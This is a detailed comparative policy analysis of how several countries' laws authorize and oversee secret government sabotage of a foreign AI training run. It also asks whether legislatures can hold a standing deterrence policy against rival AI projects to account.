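Canadian law describes the example case more directly than British law does. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, may carry out "active cyber operations" even when Canada is not under attack. These operations may degrade, disrupt or interfere with the capabilities of a foreign state or organization, if those capabilities relate to international affairs, defence or security.

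In Canada, the defence minister authorizes the operation, but only if the foreign minister has requested it or consented to it. In the example case, this gives a veto to the minister who would have to answer for relations with the country that hosts the rented machines. The American State Department can object too, but the President does not need its consent. The Canadian veto is limited, though, because both ministers sit in the same cabinet and the Prime Minister can replace either of them.

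For a defensive cyber operation, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. But defensive operations exist to protect federal networks and other important Canadian systems from online threats, and a model in training does not threaten them yet. A government would therefore struggle to justify calling the sabotage defensive to avoid the veto.

Testimony given while Parliament was considering the law sets out the main conditions (openparliament.ca, 2018). Ministers must consider whether an active operation is necessary, reasonable and proportionate, and whether other means could achieve its aim. The operation cannot cause death or bodily harm, or obstruct democracy or the course of justice. The final statute bans causing death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, so an unforeseeable accident would not necessarily violate it.

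The condition about other means could significantly delay an operation. If the friendly government might switch off the machines when asked, the defence minister would have trouble concluding that only sabotage would work. But asking takes time and might alert the developer.

Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) also forbids CSE from directing its activities at Canadians or anyone in Canada. "Canadian" includes companies incorporated in Canada, so CSE could not attack the rented machines if a Canadian cloud company owned them. It is less clear whether the Act would bar the operation if the developer employed Canadian engineers. Government lawyers could argue that the operation was directed at the model, not the people training it, but that would be hard to maintain if the operators had to take over a Canadian engineer's account.

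In Canada, as in Britain, the independent legal check covers spying but not sabotage. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve CSE's authorizations for collecting foreign intelligence but has no role in approving its active cyber operations.

An authorization can last a year and cover a whole class of activities. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body with access to almost all of CSE's records, found that early applications had given ministers too little detail to understand the range of activities they were approving. The Saskatoon radio station CKOM, which described the published report as heavily redacted, said the agency also wanted CSE to explain how its cyber operations complied with international law. Both ministers might have signed such an authorization long before day 20 without considering this developer.

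Canada has a separate committee of security-cleared legislators, but a minister can stop it from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security.

A witness said in later testimony on openparliament.ca that the Canadian armed forces may conduct cyber operations if they have a mandate for them during a mission, with authorization from the government or the cabinet. The foreign minister's statutory veto applies only to CSE.

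Sabotage by a human agent would be harder to approve. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service may take measures to reduce threats, including abroad, but it needs a warrant from a Federal Court judge if the measures would otherwise break Canadian law. The service would also have to show that the training run was a "threat to the security of Canada". The law defines such threats mainly as espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and political violence, so a judge might well refuse the warrant.

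### Ministerial directions in Australia

Australia's Intelligence Services Act 2001 authorizes different agencies to carry out different kinds of disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, may disrupt cybercrime by people overseas. Training a large model is not a crime, so the directorate could not use this power to attack a foreign training run, except perhaps to disrupt the theft of data or models for it. The directorate may also assist Australian military operations, but the armed forces would then need their own authority.

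The Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which works mainly through human sources, has a more flexible mandate. The foreign minister may direct it in writing to carry out other activities relating to the capabilities, intentions or activities of people or organizations abroad. The minister must first consult other ministers with related responsibilities but does not need their agreement. As in Britain, the minister must be satisfied that the consequences will be reasonable.

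The Act forbids the service from planning or carrying out paramilitary activities or violence against people, and allows weapons mainly for self-defence. It does not forbid damage to property or data. The service could therefore recruit an engineer to sabotage the training run, but could not blow up the building. The service would need a further ministerial authorization if the operation was likely to have a direct effect on an Australian citizen or permanent resident. It is debatable whether losing a year's work counts as a direct effect on the engineers who did it.

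No judge or legislator has to approve the direction. The Act bars the joint parliamentary committee on intelligence from reviewing particular operations, whether past, current or proposed.

Australia relies instead on the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who can enter the agencies' premises, demand documents and question officers under oath. The Inspector-General examines whether an activity was legal and proper, and can do so without waiting for a complaint. An inspection on day 40 could reveal that nobody had told the minister about the rented machines. The Inspector-General could not order the agency to stop, but if the minister ignored the warning, there would be a written record of it, much of which would stay secret.

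### Germany's new law on active measures

The Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, has traditionally collected information and left others to act on it. Germany separated its intelligence services from its police in the aftermath of Nazi rule. The coalition that took office in May 2025 promised to strengthen the intelligence agencies' "operative" capabilities, and Thiel (2026) questioned the meaning of that word in a law journal.

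On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's main legislative chamber, passed a reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). Bills then go to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, and to the federal president for signature. Under the reform, the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, may, for example, disable the computers of state hackers who are attacking Germany, according to *BND und Verfassungsschutz* (Rath, 2026).

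The German government says it is responding to Russia, China and Iran, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, complained that hostile powers disguise sabotage as accidents, which is much the same disguise that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for attacks on AI projects.

The bill's safeguards changed as it developed, and published accounts of them differ. An early Chancellery draft would have required the National Security Council to declare a special intelligence situation. It would also have required approval from two-thirds of the parliamentary control panel, a small group of Bundestag members who oversee the agencies in secret, according to Particle News' *Leaked Chancellery Draft Would Let BND Conduct Sabotage, Cyber Hackbacks*. That would have been a stronger legislative check than any in the United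 States, because opposition members with just over a third of the seats could have blocked an operation.

The draft of July 2026 had a different procedure, which Schantz (2026) analyzed in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* at the request of a civil liberties group. It required a formal determination that a foreign power's sustained and planned conduct was seriously endangering especially important interests. The BND's president would then order the type and extent of the measures. They could be directed only against a foreign power. They could not deliberately target a person's life or health outside a state of defence (the constitutional term for a war on German territory). The draft did not otherwise limit the means, and Schantz points out that it did not rule out accidental deaths.

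In August the cabinet adopted a version that expanded the duties of the Independent Control Council, which already supervised BND surveillance. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reports that the BND would need the council's approval to disable state-linked hackers' infrastructure or sabotage weapons facilities. But the article also describes the council as reviewing active measures after they happen. In the example case, whether the council acted before or after the operation would determine whether anyone independent could object on day 30.

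Schantz found another gap in the July draft, which made the council responsible only for the processing of personal data, not for the legality of operations in general. Sabotage of a training run might involve hardly any personal data. Britain and Canada have the same gap. Independent approval there grew out of privacy law, and it protects the people whose messages an agency reads much more than the owners of machines the agency damages.

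The July draft is unusual in mentioning AI. It listed disruptive technologies, such as artificial intelligence, among the possible sources of threats, and its explanatory notes cited AI developments as a possible danger to Germany's economic or social structure. These passages would help the BND justify watching a foreign training run, but to sabotage one, officials would have to show that a foreign power was already endangering Germany. That may be hard to show in the example case, where the developer is a state-backed company and its model is only a quarter trained on day 30.

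The draft's separate power to strike back against hackers fits the case even less well. It allowed the BND to delete data or disable a computer system that was the source of an imminent danger. A run with 90 days left is hardly an imminent danger, and the rented machines belong to an innocent company. Schantz also worries about innocent third parties, such as a hospital that the BND's response would hit if an attacker routed an attack through its computers. The draft even appeared to let an automated system decide whether a cyberattack was under way and how to respond, in which case no official would have approved that particular response.

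The strongest German argument for sabotaging the run would come from the government's own examples. According to Großwald, the BND could disable a foreign drone factory or chemical weapons laboratory if the threat met certain conditions. A government that saw the data center as a weapons factory might apply the same reasoning to it. However, n-tv's *BND soll künftig auch im Ausland zuschlagen dürfen* (2026) links sabotage to a state of defence, and on that reading the BND would have to refuse in peacetime.

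The July draft also created an emergency short of war, which the government could declare without publishing the declaration if a simple majority of the parliamentary control panel consented. A state of tension or defence is public and needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. Schantz considers the secret emergency unconstitutional and fears that a government could keep extending it, since hostile acts short of war can continue for years.

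Giving the BND the power to act could also expose its existing surveillance powers to constitutional objections. The Constitutional Court had tolerated wide foreign surveillance by the BND partly because the agency could not act on what it learned. Schantz argues that this justification weakens if the agency can now act. German armed forces normally need the Bundestag's consent before an armed deployment abroad, and sabotage with similar effects, such as an operation using explosives, might need it too. A German chancellor who wanted secrecy would still have reason to prefer the BND to the military, whereas an American President may prefer the military because fewer people hear of the operation in advance.

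Most of the opposition's criticism concerned surveillance at home. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that speakers from the AfD and the Left used the first reading to attack plans to enter homes and hack laptops, and warned of a new secret police. The AfD had its own motion to strengthen the BND's operational capabilities, and a Green speaker said that the BND should be able to do things it could not yet do. Foreign sabotage was apparently less controversial than domestic surveillance, although it could start a conflict with another state.

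The coalition made late changes, including an advance check on the BND's entry into homes, which Leisegang and Biselli expect to be largely ineffective (*An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, 2026). They also report that experts expect the law to reach the Constitutional Court. A ruling could narrow the power for future operations, but constitutional cases usually take far longer than an AI training run.

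### An independent commission in Japan

Japan's parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defense" on May 16, 2025. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), lists them as the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act and an act amending related laws. The laws let the authorities monitor some internet traffic for signs of an attack and then disable the attacker's equipment, even abroad. In March 2026 the cabinet set October 1 as the date for police and the Self-Defense Forces to begin these operations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026).

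In Japan, a new independent panel must approve action against hostile servers beforehand, according to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*. The Prime Minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of parliament. If there is no time to ask, officials may act first and inform the panel afterwards, which is probably why the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says the panel approves "or" reviews relevant actions. Officials must also consult the foreign minister before acting against a server in another country.

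Japan would refuse the example case before it reached the commission. The authorities may disable equipment only when necessary to prevent or limit a serious cyber incident, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. The law is aimed at attackers' equipment, such as malicious servers, while the rented machines are doing ordinary commercial work. Jiji Press describes a power to act on signs of an impending attack, and a government's prediction that someone would use the finished model for hacking months later is not such a sign.

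The result would be different if the developer's network were also the source of an attack on Japanese hospitals. The commission could then approve action to stop the attack, but it would have to make sure that the police did not use the approval to ruin the model as well. It would need members or staff with the expertise to distinguish actions that stop the attack from actions that damage the model.

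Japan's commission can refuse permission, which no U.S. congressional committee can do. But this power covers a much narrower set of operations, and nobody outside the Japanese government yet knows how the commission will respond when officials tell it that an attack is minutes away.

### Presidents and prime ministers in France and Israel

France and Israel largely leave decisions about secret sabotage to the head of state or government. French law exempts designated intelligence officers from its computer crime provisions when they act abroad to protect the nation's fundamental interests. The French parliament's intelligence delegation may not examine ongoing operations.

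In the best-known French case, agents of the foreign intelligence service sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor in July 1985 to stop it from protesting against nuclear tests. A photographer on board drowned. New Zealand police caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The French defense minister resigned, and the government dismissed the head of the service, who later said that President Mitterrand had approved the operation. Foreign detectives and French journalists were mainly responsible for exposing the operation, and they had a sunken ship and a body to investigate. If sabotage only made an AI model perform worse than expected, investigators would have much less evidence to start from.

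Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, answers to the Prime Minister and has operated without a statute of its own. A parliamentary subcommittee receives secret briefings on its work. Israel's Basic Law requires a collective decision by ministers before a war or a major military action that is almost certain to lead to one, but secretly damaging a training run would fall well below that level. In both countries, the example operation could begin on day 30 if the leader wanted it.

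### The five main systems on the four tests

In the table, Britain's and Canada's independent reviewers count as outside the executive branch because ministers cannot direct their findings. The entries for Germany are based on the assumption that the law keeps the main features of the drafts.

| Country | Who outside the executive is told? | In time? | Can they stop or change it? | Does anyone answer for it afterwards? | Result in the example case |
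|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nobody beforehand; inspectors later | Only by chance | No | The minister who signed, mostly in secret | Can start on day 30 |
| Canada | Nobody beforehand; the review agency later | Only by chance | No; the foreign minister can refuse, but belongs to the executive | Two ministers; the public may see a redacted review | Can start on day 30 if the foreign minister agrees; delayed if diplomacy might work |
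| Australia | The Inspector-General, through inspections | Possibly | No, though a warning may persuade the minister | The foreign minister and the agency, mostly in secret | Signals agency must refuse without a military operation; foreign intelligence service can act on a minister's direction |
| Germany | The Control Council; possibly the parliamentary panel | Uncertain; accounts differ on prior approval | Yes, if the council must approve first | The BND's president and the government, before the council and perhaps the courts | Probably refused in peacetime, unless officials treat the model as a weapon |
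| Japan | The independent commission | Yes, except in urgent cases | Yes | Police or defense officials, before the commission | Refused, because no cyberattack is expected |

Despite the complaints of excluded members, American legislators are told more about sabotage than their counterparts in Britain, Canada and Australia. With full notice, 44 of them would hear of the sabotage before it began, while the other three parliaments would normally hear nothing. However, the other countries' reviewers can investigate more thoroughly. An Australian Inspector-General can spend months reading an agency's files with trained staff, while an American senator may get only an afternoon's briefing.

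Ministers in a parliamentary system also face questions from legislators, and in theory they can lose their jobs if parliament loses confidence in them. These checks do not help much when the operation is secret, because legislators who do not know about the sabotage are unlikely to ask about it, and a minister who is asked will decline to comment on intelligence matters.

Germany and Japan refuse or delay the operation mainly because of the danger officials must prove, and less because of who approves it. A single minister would have to refuse to sabotage a training run under Japan's narrow test, even though a commission might approve it under Canada's broad one.

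### When allies act together

A Dutch agent may have taken part in Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear equipment, without any Dutch minister having considered the operation. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped get the malware into the Iranian plant, in an operation led by the United States and Israel. It also reported that politicians in The Hague knew nothing about it. Specialists have questioned some technical details of the story.

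Allies could divide the example operation in a similar way. Suppose American analysts produce the day 20 judgment, GCHQ already has access to the developer's network, and Canada's CSE has the best tool for sabotaging the model. Each government would decide the legal category of only its own contribution. Britain might describe its part as intelligence collection under a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner. Canadian ministers would authorize an active cyber operation on the basis of an American forecast. Lawyers in Washington would have to decide whether Canada was acting on behalf of the United States. If they decided it was, the President would have to sign a finding.

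No reviewer would see the whole operation. The congressional committees would have the forecast and perhaps the finding, but might not know whose access the plan depended on. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office could inspect the British warrant without learning that Canada had used the access to cause damage. Canada's review agency could read everything the Communications Security Establishment held and still be unable to question the American analysts.

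The third-party rule bars an intelligence agency from passing on information from a foreign partner without the partner's permission. Governments sometimes treat a country's own oversight body as a third party, which can keep the information from it. The rule can also change which agency acts. Schantz notes that the German draft let the BND use its new powers inside Germany, where the police would normally be responsible, if secrecy prevented it from sharing the underlying information. Since much of that information comes from foreign services, Schantz expects this exception to become the usual case.

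Shared intelligence can make a weak forecast look strong. If the British and Canadian governments endorse the American judgment after reading the same American report, a minister may hear that three governments agree when all three are relying on one piece of evidence. A reviewer in any of the three countries should therefore ask whether that country's own analysts had independent information about the model.

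Joint planning also lets governments seek approval wherever it is easiest to get. If Germany's lawyers refused, the planners could ask Britain, where one minister could approve the operation the same day. A refusal would stop the sabotage only if nobody else could provide what that country would have contributed. Canada's foreign minister might withhold consent because of the rented machines and then learn that an ally had attacked them anyway. But a partner whose access was indispensable could insist on leaving those machines alone, and might have more influence over the plan than any member of Congress.

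Intelligence oversight bodies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have met in a joint council since 2017 to compare their methods. In 2018 the oversight bodies of five smaller European countries warned that their powers stopped at their national borders even though intelligence was shared across them. But none of these bodies can compel records from another country's agencies, and a reviewer who suspected a joint operation might not be allowed to mention it to a foreign colleague.

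Suppose the sabotage spread to a hospital that used the same building as the rented machines. British ministers could say their officers had only collected information. The Canadian government could say its two ministers had approved damage to a model on condition that nobody was hurt. The American government could say it had warned its allies about a dangerous AI system. Even if all of these statements were true, the hospital's government would still not know who had chosen the target.

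## Whether the procedures can oversee a standing threat

In every country, the procedures for approving secret sabotage begin when somebody proposes an operation. Under a policy of deterrence, a government threatens to sabotage rival AI projects, and if the threat works, nobody proposes an attack. In the United States, the President would then sign no finding and Congress would receive no notice. Yet the policy may last for years, while officials break into foreign networks, build tools, decide which projects count as dangerous and accept some risk of war.

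Reviewing one operation at a time can also make sabotage seem more sensible than it is as a policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although cooperating would bring them the most economic growth. Real rivals face each other repeatedly, and restraint over one training run may earn restraint over the next, but a legislator who receives a finding about a single run sees only the one-time choice.

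A critic could argue on five grounds that the procedures cannot hold anyone to account for a standing threat:

1. The threat itself is not a covert action.
2. Much of the preparation counts as intelligence collection or military planning, so it needs no finding.
3. When officials finally propose an attack, they may be in a hurry, or they may have settled the matter long before.
4. The case for attacking rests on secret estimates of a rival's progress.
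5. The few legislators who hear of the attack cannot refuse it.

If all five claims are true, a government could threaten sabotage for years and then carry it out before anyone outside the executive branch had a real chance to judge the policy. Each claim has a reasonable reply, but the replies about money and public debate are more convincing than those about evidence.

### The threat itself

A warning that the United States will disable any foreign bid for AI dominance needs no finding if the President gives it in a speech, because that is an open act, or if an ambassador gives it in private, because that is diplomacy.

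This exemption covers only words. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics and suggest that if talking fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. Even as a message, sabotage would still need a finding or authorization under the military rules.

The best reply to the critic is that people can debate a declared policy. Congress argues about nuclear weapons every year without voting on whether to launch one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, mention the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Anyone could read and criticize that policy, and an administration could publish a policy on AI sabotage in the same way.

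Congress could also compare a standing threat with alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both depend largely on public promises and spending on defense, which legislators can examine without learning which foreign networks an agency has entered.

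A public debate would not necessarily favor restraint. Wildeford and Delaney expect that if China threatened American AI projects, some politicians would portray negotiation as giving in to blackmail, though antiwar feeling might encourage restraint.

Debate is also less useful if the published policy is vague. Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguity can help deterrence, and they want governments to clarify their positions in detailed, continuing talks. An American envoy might then tell Chinese officials what kind of project would provoke sabotage while most members of Congress knew only the published policy. The State Department has to send Congress the text of an international agreement, but not a record of that conversation.

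### Preparing for sabotage

A threat is worth little if the government cannot carry it out. Barnett and Scher point out that governments are slow, and they ask whether methods of sabotage would be ready in time. To be sure they were, a government would have to start preparing well before it identified a dangerous project. Much of that work would count as spying or as what the Pentagon calls "preparation of the environment."

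Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence officers "do not need much excuse to spy" on rival AI development, and that Cyber Command needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers. They consider such work part of the agencies' mandate even when the stakes are low. That is a good answer to critics who doubt that governments have the foresight to act against a rival's AI. But it also means that the United States could acquire the ability to disable many foreign AI projects before any President had decided that even one was dangerous.

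Congress's control of money is a much better check on preparing an attack than on carrying one out, because a program that lasts for years needs new money every year. Committees would therefore have several chances to ask what the money is for. The spending would have to continue because developers fix old weaknesses and attackers use up their methods. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that the supply could eventually fall to zero.

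However, a budget shows what an agency is buying, not necessarily what it intends to do with it. If a committee refused to fund access to a developer's network because it feared sabotage, it would also lose the intelligence that access provides. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying, while the armed services committees oversee Cyber Command's tools. The appropriations committees see both budgets, but their members might not realize that the access and the tools could be used together for sabotage.

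### Decisions made in a hurry or in advance

According to Barnett and Scher, mutual threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if governments can detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less than a rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to secretly advance past the permitted level. Analysts disagree about how long that would be.

Much of the disagreement concerns what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years, leaving rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the recursion.

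If they are right, an administration has little excuse for leaving Congress out. If there is plenty of time to sabotage a project, there is time to brief 44 legislators, which might take an afternoon. If Abecassis is right, officials might have no time to consult anyone, but they might also have no time to carry out the sabotage. The difficult case is in between, when a recursion takes six months and analysts notice it in the fifth.

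Fear can also make officials hurry. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. Officials in such a spiral would probably see a committee's questions as a dangerous delay.

Governments can avoid some of this hurry by planning ahead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that supporters of MAIM should want contingency war plans, so that leaders have better options "if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI development". Lawyers could take time to consider cases such as machines in a friendly country, and planners could discard the most dangerous options. But a ready plan also makes an attack easier to choose, and the Pentagon is reluctant to show its war plans to Congress.

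A President could go further by signing a standing finding or delegating approval to the Secretary of Defense, so that an attack could go ahead without a new presidential decision. The most extreme commitment would leave the decision to a machine. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He calls automated retaliation perhaps the ultimate way to make a threat credible, though he compares it to the "infamous doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

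Defenders of the present law can reply that a President who signs a specific finding remains responsible, no matter how much of the planning others did. A proposal in Lawfare would extend this idea to the government's own high-risk AI tools. Agencies could use these tools only after the President signed a determination that the benefits outweighed the risks. The President would then be responsible for a lasting capability as well as for single operations.

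Advance commitments may also be weaker than they look, because a President who had announced a red line could still decide not to enforce it. Mueller observes that leaders dislike rigid promises to retaliate, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

That is reassuring about public red lines, but not about delegated authority. It is also harder to assign responsibility when a threat outlasts the President who made it. Suppose one President declares a red line and a successor orders an attack six years later to keep the threat credible. The first can say that the declaration was meant to prevent attacks, and the second can say that backing down would have ruined the country's reputation.

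### Evidence about a rival's progress

To justify sabotaging a training run, analysts have to find out what the developer is doing and predict what the finished model will be able to do and what its owner will gain from it. Espionage can help mainly with the first task. Delaney notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than using espionage to follow its development.

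Even current work is easy to misread. Foreign analysts can estimate how many chips and data centers a country has, but Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new type of model.

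Something like the second mistake has already happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This shows that American officials can miss an advance. It isn't evidence that they raise false alarms, though a government that has been surprised once may overreact to the next sign of progress.

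A large training run is fairly easy to detect, but Barnett and Scher warn that other countries might get no early warning if a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a little extra training of an existing model. Observers also cannot tell from a data center what a model is for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets.

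Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. This objection applies most clearly to open strikes. Officials might accept weaker evidence for secret sabotage because it seems inexpensive and unlikely to lead to war. But the rival might discover the sabotage, and secrecy would not help the people harmed by a mistaken attack.

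Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could advance in steps so small that no single step seemed to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were building the next generation without human help. Delaney, writing alone, still considers this line fuzzy because developers can automate their research gradually.

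In the example case, analysts judged the training run "dangerous" on day 20 but did not report a recursion, so Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line would not justify the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja do recommend gradually escalating interference with a rival that ignores warnings, but nobody in the example case has warned the developer. A committee member could raise both points without technical training.

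Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor intelligence is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM does not create it. They are right that governments would misjudge one another without MAIM, but a government that has spent years preparing sabotage can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that has not.

The prediction about what the owner will gain is perhaps the least certain. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that artificial general intelligence would let a country overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed to disarm a nuclear power, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If Fearon is right, even a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would not show that its owner could dominate the United States. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect their decision to attack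 more than the truth will. An investigator should therefore ask which experts the President heard from.

Officials have a strong argument against publishing their evidence. If the developer learned how the United States had followed its training run, it would cut off that access, making later estimates worse and mistaken attacks more likely. The argument is weaker for withholding the evidence from the intelligence committees, which regularly handle similar secrets.

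Some evidence would be easier to share. CNAS (2026) wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. If officials agreed on a method before a crisis, a committee could compare the day 20 judgment with it. Evidence from inspections would be even less sensitive, because the rival would already know how the United States had obtained it, but inspections are hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a nuclear test ban could be summed up as a disagreement over how many on-site inspections to allow each year.

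Analysts outside the team that made a forecast can also check it before it reaches the President. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates joint estimates by the intelligence agencies, so cuts to that office could weaken such checks. In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a co-author of the 2004 law that created the office accepts that the office had grown bloated, but complains that a Trump loyalist is clearing it out without regard to merit and that Congress is "AWOL".

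### Legislators who cannot refuse

Committee members have no veto, but officials may have considered their views when choosing the target and the method. People who expect to explain a plan to skeptical legislators tend to drop the parts they would be embarrassed to defend. A standing policy should strengthen this tendency, because the same officials return to the same committees every year to ask for money. Officials who expect a question about the rented machines may leave those machines out of the plan.

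Nobody can say how often this happens, since few people record the proposals they decide not to make. It also depends on officials expecting to tell the committees. In a report on the 2008 intelligence bill, quoted in FAS's *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*, the House Intelligence Committee said it had discovered that the agencies had carried out a "significant" covert action without giving Congress the notice the law required. The agencies said the failure was inadvertent.

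That explanation may well be true, but it is not comforting, because honest oversights become more likely when the same staff interfere with one foreign project after another.

### Public threats and hidden attacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to know that others are ready to sabotage their projects, but they also value sabotage that looks like bad luck. In the example case, if the developer blames faulty chips, it learns nothing about the danger of racing and may start another run on day 121.

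Hendrycks and Khoja resolve part of this tension by arguing that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not rely on retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who attacked. The risk of sabotage can be enough to discourage a project, just as drivers slow down on a road where they know the police use unmarked cars. Fearon's chapter suggests another way this might work. When a military system fails, its operators may not know whether an enemy or their own mistake caused the failure. A developer that knew of the general threat might similarly lose confidence in its own results.

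But this kind of suspicion is dangerous because the developer might blame the United States for its own mistake, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival cannot learn that from an attack nobody notices.

To send that message, the United States could privately admit its role to the rival government. The operation would probably still be a covert action, because the legal definition refers to public acknowledgment. Foreign officials would know who had sabotaged the training run, while 40 members of the intelligence committees might have only a vague description of a covert action.

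Voters could debate whether to threaten sabotage, but they could not find out whether the government had carried it out, or how often. Supporters of the policy could credit the threat if rival projects slowed down, and ask for more sabotage if those projects sped up. Barnett and Scher note that much of the history of international sabotage is probably classified, so independent researchers would struggle to determine whether the policy worked.

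### Whether oversight weakens the threat

Officials may object that a threat is less credible if they must consult legislators before acting on it. This would be a serious objection to a congressional veto, because a rival could hope that a divided committee would block the attack. It is a weak objection to a requirement that Congress be notified, because in the example case the President takes ten days to decide and a full briefing might add a few hours. Leaks are a greater danger, since one newspaper report could end the United States' access to the developer's network.

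Support from Congress could make the threat more credible. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats to sabotage AI projects are credible, partly because the attacker would risk severe retaliation, and they warn that a government might mistake a real threat for a bluff. A rival would have less reason to suspect a bluff if members of both parties had voted for the policy, because the threat would probably survive a change of President. If Congress debated and rejected the policy, the threat would lose force, but the President would learn before any attack that the policy lacked support.

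Delaney has tried to estimate the probabilities in a case where China threatens American projects. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. On these estimates, the whole sequence has about a 25 percent chance of happening.

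These are one researcher's guesses. Delaney doubts that China would act, partly because starting such attacks may be "psychologically and institutionally difficult", and expects the American government to be democratically accountable enough to prefer a settlement to a world war. But the analysis mostly treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity, so it doesn't explain how voters or legislators would influence a decision that officials made in secret.

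A vote for the policy could not replace notice of a particular attack, because in voting to deter AI dominance, members would not have approved damaging a company in a friendly country. A President might still treat the vote as permission. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and later Presidents used that law to fight groups that most members had never heard of when they voted.

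### Who decided what before day 20

In the example case, if the United States already had a policy of deterrence, other people would have made many of the important choices long before the President approved the sabotage. The table gives one plausible history.

| When | Decision | Who probably made it | Who outside the executive branch might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the run | Announce that the United States will not let a rival achieve AI dominance | The President and White House staff | Everyone, though not where the line is |
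| Eighteen months before | Choose the signs that make a project dangerous | Intelligence analysts | The intelligence committees, if they ask |
| A year before | Build tools for degrading training runs | Cyber Command or the CIA | The committees that oversee and fund the agency, in general terms |
| Six months before | Conclude that such an attack could be a traditional military activity | Pentagon lawyers | Probably nobody |
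| Day 5 | Enter the developer's network through the rented machines | The NSA | The intelligence committees, if the NSA considers the operation significant |

By day 20, the analysts are only checking whether this training run shows the signs that they or their colleagues chose eighteen months earlier. If those signs were badly chosen, even careful analysts will reach the wrong conclusion.

The President's choice on day 30 is also narrower than it looks. The NSA may have entered through the rented machines because they were poorly protected, and that access might be useful only for an attack that puts the friendly country's company at risk. An attack that spared the company might have been possible if someone had prepared it a year earlier, but the President may never hear of that option.

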